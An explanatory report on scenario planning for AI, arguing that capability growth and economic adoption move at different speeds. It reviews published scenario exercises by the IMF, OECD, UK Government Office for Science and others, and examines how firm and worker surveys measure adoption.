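# Scenario planning for AI diffusion speed: why capability and economic adoption can move at different rates

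## What capability, adoption and diffusion mean, and what scenarios are for

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when nobody can forecast the future precisely enough to rely on a single number. Planners write a few contrasting accounts of what might happen and test their plans against each one. For artificial intelligence (AI), the accounts have to distinguish how fast AI systems improve from how fast people and firms put them to use. A single date for when AI "arrives" hides the difference between these two speeds, which is large in late 2026.

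METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long a human expert needs to finish them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Such figures depend on a chosen success rate. For example, METR's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

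Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that it grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 2.2% since 1947. In the third quarter alone it grew at an annualised 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but the Bureau had first estimated 3.6%, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far. They think the pickup of recent years mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They did most of that analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

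These facts are consistent, because a model may be able to do a week's work even if no one has given it that much to do.

### From a model to a changed profession

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's large effects to take decades, divide a technology's path into invention, innovation and diffusion. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing their work in Jotwell in June 2026, gave a new language model as an example of invention, a legal research tool as innovation, and law firms taking up the tool as diffusion. It helps to treat adoption as a separate stage from diffusion, because a whole profession can take many years to change after a single firm chooses to use a tool.

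**Invention** is the scientific or engineering act of creation. For example, an AI company trains a new large language model (a system that learns from text and produces text), and tests show that it handles legal questions better than the previous one. These tests measure capability, which is what an AI system can do when tested or well deployed, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Passing the bar exam is a demonstration of capability, but it is easy to read too much into it. Narayanan remarks in the slides *AI as Normal Technology* that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

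**Innovation** turns the invention into something people can use. A software company builds a legal research product by connecting the model to a database of court decisions, having it cite the passages it relies on, and trying to stop it from inventing cases. Preventing invented cases can take most of the effort. Lawyers are accountable to the court if they file an invented precedent, so a tool that is usually right may still be unsellable.

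**Adoption** is the decision of a person or firm to use AI for some of its work. Suppose a firm of 200 lawyers buys the product, and 50 of them use it for one research question in ten. A survey that asks firms whether they use AI would count this firm as a user. But if all the lawyers handle the same number of questions, the firm uses the product for only 2.5% of its research questions. Narayanan shows the same gap for the whole United States, using figures that are now dated. About 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

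**Diffusion** is the spread of use through the economy, including the changes to work, rules and organisations that use requires. For the legal product, it would mean that most firms do most of their research with it. It would also mean that clients stop paying by the hour for work that takes minutes, that firms find another way to train the juniors who used to do that work, and that courts settle who is responsible for citations the product generates.

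Narayanan matches each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks (standard tests of models) for invention, "uplift studies" (which measure how much better people perform with a tool than without it) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the economy's later adaptation. Much confusion about AI's progress comes from using evidence about one stage to settle a question about another, such as citing a benchmark result to show that law firms have changed, or flat productivity to show that models have stopped improving.

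Any one capability goes through these stages in order, but the stages overlap in time. Once the firm has the research product, its supplier can swap in a better model overnight without the firm making another decision. Adoption also affects capability. Narayanan argues that AI now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption holds back innovation. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. A planner therefore cannot treat capability and adoption as fully independent, even when describing them separately.

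### The economic and financial terms

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, adds to productivity across the economy for many years. Carollo and colleagues list three marks of one: it spreads widely, it leads to related innovations, and the core technology keeps improving. Only the last is about capability. They think AI appears to have all three and is likely to have large, lasting effects on productivity, though the size and timing of those effects are considerably uncertain.

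Output per hour can rise simply because workers get more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for this by measuring output per combined unit of labour and capital. The distinction matters more than usual now because the AI boom is also a boom in equipment investment. A country that builds many data centres has more capital per worker whether or not the data centres make anyone's work more efficient.

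Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. An AI company can also take on a compute commitment, a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years regardless of customer demand. Revenue is what customers pay a business for its goods or services over a given period. Capex responds to what investors expect AI to become, while revenue depends on what customers already use it for. The two are therefore separated by the adoption lag, the time between a capability becoming available and its reaching a stated level of use.

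### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, and can be checked against later events. "Labour productivity will grow by 3% in 2028" and "there is a one in five chance that labour productivity will grow by 3% in 2028" are both forecasts. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one possible future, used to test plans, with or without a probability. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, describe the usual product as a small set of contrasting scenarios and say explicitly that the aim is not to predict. A set of scenarios fails if it leaves out what then happens or would not have changed anyone's decision, but a single scenario does not fail just because it never comes true.

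Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, made the classic case against relying on forecasts. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are right more often than not. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they do well and win trust while conditions hold, then miss the large shift that makes a whole strategy obsolete. His evidence is the record of the best-known American economic forecasters, who were quite successful for more than half the period after 1970 but badly wrong on four occasions, all around turning points. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was for 2.1% growth in 1982, but output fell by 1.8%.

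When the range of forecasts is wide, planning on the average can also mislead. Suppose a company is deciding whether to borrow for a data centre, with the loan due in six years. Half of the evidence suggests that customers will arrive in four years and half suggests fourteen. The average is nine, which no one believes, and a company that plans on nine rejects the project. A company that works through both cases sees that it can repay the loan only in the first, and it can look for a plan that survives either, such as building a third of the site now, taking an option on the rest and borrowing for longer. A forecaster who published the whole spread of outcomes would reveal the same split, but a scenario also has to explain how each outcome would come about, which helps the company decide what to watch.

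Wack separates real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, the flood will reach the cities downstream within days. AI has predetermined elements too. Companies have already announced many of the data centres that Carollo and colleagues expect to push investment even higher. Where construction has begun and loans have been signed, the payments will fall due whether AI diffuses quickly or slowly.

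### Shell before the oil shock

The French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military were using scenarios in the 1950s, as Chermack and colleagues recount, and Shell brought the method into business. Wack developed Shell's version with his colleague Edward Newland. Their first attempts failed. One, for Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's oil regulations, to give four scenarios. Wack found that combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting advice. He calls these "first-generation" scenarios, which help planners learn what to ask but give them no basis for a decision. A pair of AI scenarios that differ only in whether adoption takes five years or fifteen would be open to the same criticism.

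The planners made more progress by studying the people who would make the choices. They compared each oil-producing country's reserves with its ability to spend the income usefully, and found that no country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could sensibly spend. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would shrink relative to its production. Each had good reason to hold back oil and let the price rise. The planners came to see the end of cheap, plentiful oil as predetermined, with only the date and the size of the price rise in doubt.

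In September 1972, Shell's planners showed its top managers two families of scenarios. In one, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement was up for renegotiation. The other assumed, as most managers did, that there would somehow be enough oil, and spelled out what that would require. One version of this second family needed three miracles at once: huge finds in every oil province, producers willing to drain their reserves for money they could not use, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity. The same exercise works on any confident AI timeline. A planner can list everything that has to go right together, then judge whether the timeline still looks like the default.

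The shock came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than the scenario had placed it. Scenario planning can help identify how a change might happen, as Wack's team did, without reliably predicting when.

Shell's planners added two "phantom" scenarios to their 1973 set, in which the disruption arrived 5 or 15 years late. These were the typical times needed to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay it off. The planners did not believe in either delay, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a change that failed to arrive. This approach fits the AI problem unusually well because a data centre also takes time to build and pay off, and a delay in AI revenue does its damage when it lasts longer than the owner can keep paying.

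By Wack's own account, the scenarios helped Shell less than the legend suggests. After the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them. He concluded that scenarios needed to change how managers pictured the world, and that six had been far too many. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) add in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that the method took root only after training, coordination and a redesign of Shell's whole planning system. According to the management magazine *strategy+business*, most companies that write scenarios struggle to make decisions with them. Shell's experience is a good argument for the method, but it doesn't establish a track record, because it involves one firm that saw one shock coming, and the fullest account is by the man who ran the work.

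Later cases were similar. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners wrote scenarios in the mid-2000s that gave commercial spaceflight a large role. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. In 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, based on the old assumptions, though the centre's strategy later included some of the rejected ideas. Chermack and colleagues also describe a study of 24 large Australian companies, many of which treated climate scenarios as a disclosure formality.

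### The questions in order

A planner who wants AI scenarios that are relevant to a decision needs to answer eight questions. They come in this order because most of the answers depend on earlier ones.

1. What should vary between the scenarios: capability, adoption, or both?
2. Where do capability and adoption stand today, and how good are the measurements?
3. What slows the use of AI, and which of those obstacles would a better model remove?
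4. How long does it take to get from an available capability to a given level of use?
5. What does the use yield? Output depends on how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how much of that work people actually do with it, and how much they save each time.
6. Who pays in the meantime, and how long can they keep paying?
7. How likely is each path?
8. Which observations, chosen in advance, would show which path is under way?

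## Deciding what to vary: capability, adoption or both

Planners learn from scenarios by comparing them. If two scenarios for 2031 differ in only one assumption, a planner can trace their other differences back to it, but if they differ in six, the planner can't tell which assumptions caused which differences. The choice of what to vary therefore determines which questions planners can use a set of scenarios to answer.

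Scenario writers who vary only capability assume that use follows from whatever the models can do, so their scenarios cannot show an adoption gap. If they vary only adoption, they leave out a technical plateau, where the models stop improving even though customers are eager to use them. Varying everything covers more futures but makes the scenarios hard to learn from.

### One technology, two speeds of adoption

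In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ran an exercise that varied adoption and held capability fixed. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), published in April, describes the method and conclusions. The participants were about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts from institutions including the Federal Reserve Board, Google DeepMind and RAND. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on AI's economic effects, helped write the two scenarios.

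In both, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and has the technical capacity for most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s. The designers took this timetable from the heads of the leading AI companies. They knew it was much faster than the median economic forecast, but they wanted to prepare for events outside normal experience. Fixing the timetable in advance also let participants discuss what would happen if the technology worked instead of arguing about whether it would.

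In the "baseline diffusion" scenario, the powerful systems exist but spread unevenly. Many countries pass restrictive AI rules and protect jobs. Professional licensing and the cost of human supervision limit AI in services, while safety standards slow the arrival of robots in mines, factories and building sites. In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, companies adopt AI to cut costs and face few legal limits, and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) help spread it further. Robots build more robots, and some firms operate with no employees.

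The baseline also contains a financial shock. Data-centre construction continues through 2026, but in 2027 returns disappoint, investors begin to doubt AI companies' projections, and firms that raised money for data centres face "a reckoning". AI still reaches expert level on schedule because the design holds capability fixed. This is a strong assumption, since technical progress depends on many of the same data centres.

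The organisers formed six groups of seven or eight people, each with two facilitators, and gave every group one scenario and particular topics, such as growth, jobs, migration or financial stability. In the first session, "Status Quo", the groups worked out what would follow if governments changed nothing. In the second, "Governments Respond", they added the policies they thought likely or important. This order helps to separate the effects of diffusion from the effects of policy, but only partly, because governments in the baseline are already restricting AI and protecting jobs.

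Participants expected AI to raise output in both scenarios, and by more in the runaway one. In the baseline, they expected lightly regulated industries to pull ahead of others, and older workers to fare better than younger ones because licences, unions and political protection shelter them more. They saw a more direct risk to banks in the runaway scenario, where mass job losses could leave household debts unpaid. Runaway automation would also reduce rich countries' demand for migrants, whereas under slow diffusion displaced workers might move to countries that had not yet automated their jobs.

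Participants judged that slow, uneven adoption would leave existing fiscal, monetary and financial frameworks largely workable, while rapid adoption would strain them all. Taxes on wages would bring in less, especially in countries that buy AI services from abroad. The groups favoured benefits that do not depend on having a job, better taxation of capital income, and closer monitoring of lenders' exposure to AI. They also warned that some of the financial risk arrives before the gains, because asset prices and borrowing respond to expectations.

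All of this is judgement. The exercise produced no numbers, so a finance ministry could not use it to estimate how much revenue it would lose, and Barhoumi and colleagues do not say how many participants held each view. The exercise is useful for its chains of cause and effect, such as the one from licensing rules to younger workers' job losses, which economists could test. There is also a problem with the fixed assumption. As Barhoumi and colleagues summarise it, AI in both scenarios would replace human workers across sectors by the early 2030s. That would require adoption as well as capability, which is hard to reconcile with a baseline in which adoption is slow.

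### Capability alone

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, varies capability across four paths, in which technical progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It gives none of them a probability. It scores each path on nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects, and translates it into the length of task that the best systems would complete in half of attempts. For software engineering in mid-2030, that length is four hours if progress stalls, two days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates.

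Modest changes in the rate of progress produce these wide gaps. The task length had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would double eight times, a 256-fold increase, in the 56 months from October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends, to mid-2030. On the slower path, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, so the task length doubles fewer than five times and increases roughly 25-fold.

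Capability figures in scenarios go out of date quickly. In the OECD paper's stalled path, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles once from its 2025 level and then stops at four hours. METR's measurements, quoted in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), had already reached about 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD paper came out. A plateau is still possible, but it would have to start from a higher level.

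Hobbs and colleagues mention adoption only in passing, noting that use of existing systems would keep spreading after a stall in progress and that rapid technical progress could coincide with slower public adoption. A planner can use their paper to describe what the technology might do in 2030, but needs another source for the number of people using it.

The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, last updated in August 2026, uses the same design but adds probabilities. Over the next 36 months, it gives a 5% chance to a plateau, 50% to progress at the recent pace and 45% to acceleration. These projections differ only in the speed of technical progress, and the institute treats adoption as a consequence of it. Yet the institute also describes an "execution gap" between what AI can technically do and what organisations achieve with it, and calls this gap the central determinant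 of AI's realised impact. If that is right, the projections leave out the most important variable.

The omission also affects the advice. Of the institute's 33 recommended measures, it considers 20 worth taking under any projection and reserves five for acceleration, including contingency plans for rapid job losses. But people lose jobs to AI only when employers use it. If models improved quickly but firms were slow to adopt them, the plans would take effect with few people displaced. Many people might also lose their jobs without the plans taking effect, if firms rapidly adopted a technology that had stopped improving.

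The institute counts the spread of AI agents in companies' everyday operations as one signal of how fast capability is growing, so a burst of adoption, perhaps from a price cut, could be mistaken for faster technical progress.

### Six variables at once

The Government Office for Science varies six factors: capability, adoption, who controls and can obtain the best models, how secure AI is, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. It scores each from 1 to 5 for 2030. The scale is relative to the present, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use.

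| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Access | Security | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The method dates from the first edition in 2023. Combining two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties gave 32 scenarios. The team discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the team separated job displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. This was an improvement, because a firm can use AI extensively and still keep its staff.

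Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of adoption. In Open Frontier, businesses can adapt AI cheaply because good "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify, are available. This is a plausible reason for faster adoption. But the scenario also has weaker security and a world splitting into American and Chinese blocs, so a reader cannot tell what effect cheap models would have by themselves.

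Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are even harder to compare. Their adoption scores differ by a single point, but Augmented Growth has an economic boom and stable unemployment, while Transformation Economy has unemployment at recession levels and loses almost all the expected growth. In the narratives, most of the damage comes from firms replacing workers instead of assisting them, and from profits flowing abroad. Someone who looked only at capability and adoption might blame the slightly higher adoption instead.

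The table has no scenario with high capability and low adoption. Wherever capability scores 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. The Government Office for Science explains that its team generally assumed better AI would be used more, although legal, organisational and cultural barriers could break that link. A department that tests a policy against all five scenarios will therefore not have tested it against anything like the IMF's baseline.

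The gap matters most to lenders. The UK narratives include a market correction in 2028, but only in the two scenarios where technical progress slows. In the IMF's baseline, investors lose confidence in 2027 even though the technology is on course to reach expert level. A lender who had read only the UK scenarios could conclude that loans to AI companies are safe as long as the models keep improving.

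### Four combinations of capability and adoption

Crossing capability and adoption gives a grid of four cells, which makes missing combinations easy to spot. "Fast" and "slow" need definitions, or readers will supply their own. Here, capability is fast if, by the end of 2030, AI can do most of a remote employee's work to a professional standard. It is slow if models improve on those of late 2026 but still need people to set up and check long, open-ended work.

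Adoption is best measured against what AI can do at the time. The affected share is the fraction of the economy's labour tasks that AI can usefully perform or assist. The diffusion share is the fraction of instances of those tasks that people do with AI. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of all work done with AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI could be used for 20% of all work if capability advances slowly and 60% if it advances quickly, and that people actually use it for 10% of that work if adoption is slow and 60% if it is fast. If both are slow, people do 2% of all work with AI. Speeding up capability alone raises this to 6%, and speeding up adoption alone raises it to 12%. Adding those two gains to the original 2% gives 16%, but the figure when both are fast is 36%. A planner therefore cannot work out the joint case by adding up scenarios that change one thing at a time.

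The 200-lawyer law firm, which uses its AI research product for 2.5% of its research questions, is an example of what each cell might look like in 2031.

If capability and adoption both advance quickly, AI systems handle most matters from the first email to the final draft. The firm has a few dozen lawyers, who win clients, appear in court and answer for the results. It charges fixed fees and has stopped hiring junior lawyers. Its main competitor has hardly any staff.

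If capability advances quickly but adoption is slow, a law firm can buy the same AI systems at the same price as it could if adoption were fast. But a court rule requires a named lawyer to check every line of a filing, the firm's insurer will not cover unsupervised work, and the partners still bill by the hour. The firm therefore uses AI for perhaps a tenth of what it could, and a data centre built to serve firms like this one is short of customers.

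The combination of slow capability and fast adoption is easy to overlook. In this scenario, the models are only somewhat better than those of 2026 and are still unreliable on long cases, but nearly every firm has reorganised around them. Software checks citations automatically, and staff know which questions to give the models. Research that used to take a day takes an hour. The gains are large for several years, then level off because firms are already using what the models can do.

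When capability and adoption are both slow, the firm has more AI licences than in 2026, but the working day is much the same. Some lawyers are enthusiastic about the tools, others have given up on them, and the juniors still do most of the research.

The published scenarios fill this grid unevenly. The right-hand column below holds those whose writers do not say clearly how fast adoption would be.

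| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption | Adoption left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast capability** | Barhoumi and colleagues: baseline diffusion | Barhoumi and colleagues: runaway diffusion. Government Office for Science: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off. appliedAI Institute: accelerated pace | Hobbs and colleagues: progress continues, progress accelerates. appliedAI Institute: continued pace |
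| **Slow capability** | Government Office for Science: Slow Burn | Government Office for Science: Open Frontier | Hobbs and colleagues: progress stalls, progress slows. appliedAI Institute: plateau |

Some placements are debatable. Open Frontier, for example, scores only 3 for adoption, which puts it near the border. The general pattern is clearer, because only the IMF's baseline, of all these scenarios, describes highly capable AI that people are slow to adopt. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also starts from paths of capability in its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios.

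Other charts of the debate do not separate capability from adoption. One from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sorts commentators by how quickly they expect AI to affect the workforce and by whether they expect workers to gain. It places Narayanan and Kapoor at the slow end, as "the patient". Someone who thought the models were about to stall would be placed at the same end, yet the two views imply different decisions about whether to build a data centre, how to train staff and what to watch for.

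The grid is a check on coverage, and its cells alone are no better than Wack's "first-generation" scenarios. A cell becomes useful once its writer explains who is holding back, why, and what would change their minds. The IMF's baseline partly does this by including licensing rules and supervision costs. The cells are also not equally likely, since more reliable models should attract more users, other things being equal.

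### How far ahead to look, and how many scenarios to write

The choice of time horizon can by itself determine the result. Almost any technology seems slow to spread over two years, while over forty the differences between most adoption paths disappear. The appliedAI Institute's projection covers 36 months, but by its own estimates public bodies take 12 to 24 months to buy something and a data centre takes two to four years to go from decision to operation, so a data centre approved at the start might not open before the projection ends.

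A fixed end date can also leave too little time for adoption to lag behind capability. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work from 2029 onwards and has displaced a large proportion of cognitive workers by 2030. That gives firms two years at most to buy the systems, learn to trust them and reorganise. The Government Office for Science adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario, but the scores stop at 2030, so a slower version of the scenario would get a low adoption score or not appear at all. The IMF's five-year window has a similar weakness. Expert-level AI arrives only towards the end of it, so the exercise cannot distinguish late adoption from no adoption.

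The planning horizon can change which cell a scenario belongs in. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A planner whose horizon ended in 2030 would classify that scenario as slow capability and miss the later arrival of superintelligence.

It makes sense to start from the decision and plan at least until its longest commitment ends, for example with the last loan payment or the end of a degree course. Dated checkpoints help more than a single end point. For a six-year loan, the levels of AI use in years two, four and six matter more than an exact description of 2040.

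The number of scenarios depends on how many variables the planner wants to understand. Isolating the effect of each of six variables takes at least seven scenarios, a reference plus one for each change. That is more than the six that Wack found far too many, and it still doesn't show how the variables interact. With two variables that each take two values, four scenarios cover every combination.

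The number of scenarios varies widely between exercises. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five core scenarios with two endings each. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations worked through two scenarios, looking for steps worth taking in 2026 whichever future arrived. Ten endings may suit someone exploring the subject, but a board with only an afternoon will probably get more from two scenarios.

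Sets of three scenarios are popular, but a known risk is that readers take the middle one as the forecast. A 2023 article in the IMF's magazine, F&D, warned policymakers against planning for a single scenario and offered three, ranging from business as usual to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental work. A reader who accepts that warning can still pick the middle scenario and plan only for that. Using an even number of scenarios doesn't solve the problem. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted mostly expected something like the middle two of the four paths, even though all of them found a wide range plausible.

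A scenario's name can have the same effect. Barhoumi and colleagues state that there is no single "baseline" AI future that policymakers can assume, but they call one of their two scenarios the baseline. A name that describes the scenario's cause, such as "licensed and supervised", might have been better.

Readers are less likely to mistake the middle scenario for the most likely one when the scenarios do not lie along a single line from less AI to more. A lender with time for only three could choose fast capability with fast adoption, fast capability with slow adoption, and slow capability with fast adoption. The first two differ only in adoption, and the first and third differ only in capability. None of the three is a compromise between the other two. To judge which is most likely, the lender would need evidence beyond the order in which they are listed.

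## Measuring how far capability and adoption have got

Adoption rates published in 2026 range from 18% of firms to 88% of organisations, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A planner who uses one of these percentages as the share of work done with AI could give a scenario a starting figure that is wrong by a factor of more than ten.

### Three measures of capability

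A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. The tests are easy to repeat and the scores are easy to compare, but scores stop being informative as the best models approach 100%, which has happened on many tests that were hard in 2025. Test designers prefer questions with one checkable answer, which a lot of paid work doesn't have.

Task length has no ceiling as a measure, because there is always a longer task. The latest reading is about a working week, up from 12 hours in February 2026. The success rate matters as much as the length. If a model completes half of its week-long tasks, someone still has to check which ones it completed. The length is shorter at a success rate that an employer would accept without checking. METR's November update also concerns abilities relevant to AI research, so it is weaker evidence about work such as running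 a hospital ward.

The third measure is the price of reaching a given test score. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that this price has been falling about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell far faster, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, so the price history of one test is a poor guide to the rest. This measure also leaves out the cost of the people who work with the model. If a lawyer who costs $100 an hour spends six minutes checking an answer, the check costs $10 however little the answer cost.

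A usable starting point states how long a task AI can complete, at what success rate and at what price. These three measures don't show what share of the economy's tasks AI could affect. Estimating that share requires going through the tasks and judging which ones AI can help with.

### Counting firms

The main American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The fullest account of its AI questions is *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues. The survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, covering nearly every non-farm employer type down to firms with $1,000 in receipts. Each business gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks for a year. About 117,000 responded during a special AI supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, a response rate of around 10%. The survey's error bars account for sampling error but not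 for the possibility that AI users were more or less willing than other businesses to reply.

The core question is whether the business used AI in any of its business functions in the last two weeks. In the supplement, 18% of firms had. Weighting firms by number of employees raises this to 32%, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. The weighted figure is the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI in any function, not the share who use it themselves.

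Newer figures are similar. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the national adoption rate between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* reports that adoption in August ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest. Most firms are small, so the national rate must be near the bottom of that range.

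A firm that answers yes when surveyed about AI use may use it very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. The percentage of firms answering yes can also stay flat while AI use grows a lot, since a firm that goes from one AI task to fifty was already counted.

Other surveys of firms give much higher rates. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The respondents and the wording differ from the Census Bureau's, so the gap between 18% and 69% doesn't show how fast use is growing.

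The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* in October. It is based on telephone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 businesses between January and April, and 50 longer follow-up interviews. In the first wave, in early 2025, 16% of 3,500 businesses were using at least one AI technology, according to Technopolis, a research firm that worked on that wave. Use had doubled by the second wave, but a smaller proportion of adopters reported productivity gains.

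The proportion of AI-using firms that report a gain can fall even if AI has not become less useful. Firms that expect the most from a tool tend to buy it first, and recent buyers have had less time to reorganise around it. If, for example, use rose from 16% to 32% of firms while the proportion of users reporting a gain fell from 60% to 45%, the share of all firms reporting a gain would rise from 9.6% to 14.4%. The gains are also self-reported, so a change between survey waves may partly be a change in what managers expect.

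### Counting workers, hours and tasks

Surveys of workers give higher adoption figures than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of 18% of firms with the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey in which about 41% of workers reported using generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, cites 43% for American workers in early 2026 and about 36% for British ones.

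The Census supplement happens to give the same figure, 41%, for the share of workers employed by firms that said some of their staff used AI in work tasks. If both figures were right, every worker in those firms would have to use AI and nobody elsewhere could. More likely, some managers do not know what their staff use, or people who answer online surveys use AI more than average, and both may well be true.

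Adoption looks much lower when measured by hours of use than by the share of people who use AI. More than two thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed use AI regularly, but their use averages only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. These figures cover executives, who are not typical workers.

The best evidence on tasks comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) added task questions to four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey between August 2025 and May 2026. They couldn't ask each respondent about thousands of possible tasks, so they first established each worker's detailed occupation, then showed the ten most important tasks for it according to O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Workers picked the tasks they regularly do, and then the ones they had used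 generative AI to help with. The adoption rate for each task is the number of workers who used AI for it divided by the number who regularly do it.

Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Rates are highest for data analysis, interpretation and writing, and lowest for manual work and personal services. People doing nearly the same job often differ in whether they use it, and a planner who looked only at which tasks AI can do would miss this. Existing scores of how exposed each task is to generative AI account for 7% to 44% of the variation in use, depending on the score.

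Even a task-level rate overstates the diffusion share, which counts *instances* of a task. The rate counts a worker who used AI for one report last month the same as one who uses it for every report. If 40% of the people who write reports use AI, each for one report in four, AI is involved in 10% of reports. No survey yet measures instances across the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, point out that no representative source even links the time workers spend using AI to O\*NET's tasks.

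Spending rises with use, but it also depends on price. If prices fall 13-fold and a firm does ten times as much with AI, its bill falls by almost a quarter. Spending also leaves out free use, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI, most of it free or nearly so, is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers. The same report puts global corporate investment in AI at $582 billion in 2025, but that total consists of share purchases, mergers and similar deals, so it reflects what investors expect from AI companies. Customers' payments to those companies are much smaller and a better guide to use.

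### Observed exposure

AI companies can see what people do with their models, which no survey can. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used its records to build a measure called observed exposure. It takes five steps:

1. List the tasks of about 800 occupations from O\*NET.
2. Give each task a feasibility rating, using a scale that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task gets 1 if a language model alone could at least double its speed, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.
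3. Count a feasible task as covered if Claude's work-related traffic includes enough of it.
4. Give full weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude completely, and half weight to tasks where it assists.
5. Average the tasks in each occupation by the time workers spend on them.

Suppose a lawyer spends 40% of the week on research with Claude's help, 20% on routine letters that Claude writes alone, and the rest in court. The research counts at half weight and contributes 0.20. The letters count in full and contribute another 0.20, so the lawyer's observed exposure is 0.40.

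In computing and mathematical occupations, a language model could in principle speed up 94% of tasks, but recorded use of Claude covers only 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, while about 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have none. Authorising drug refills is a feasible task for a language model, but it never appeared in the records. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that model limitations, legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checking may all contribute to such gaps.

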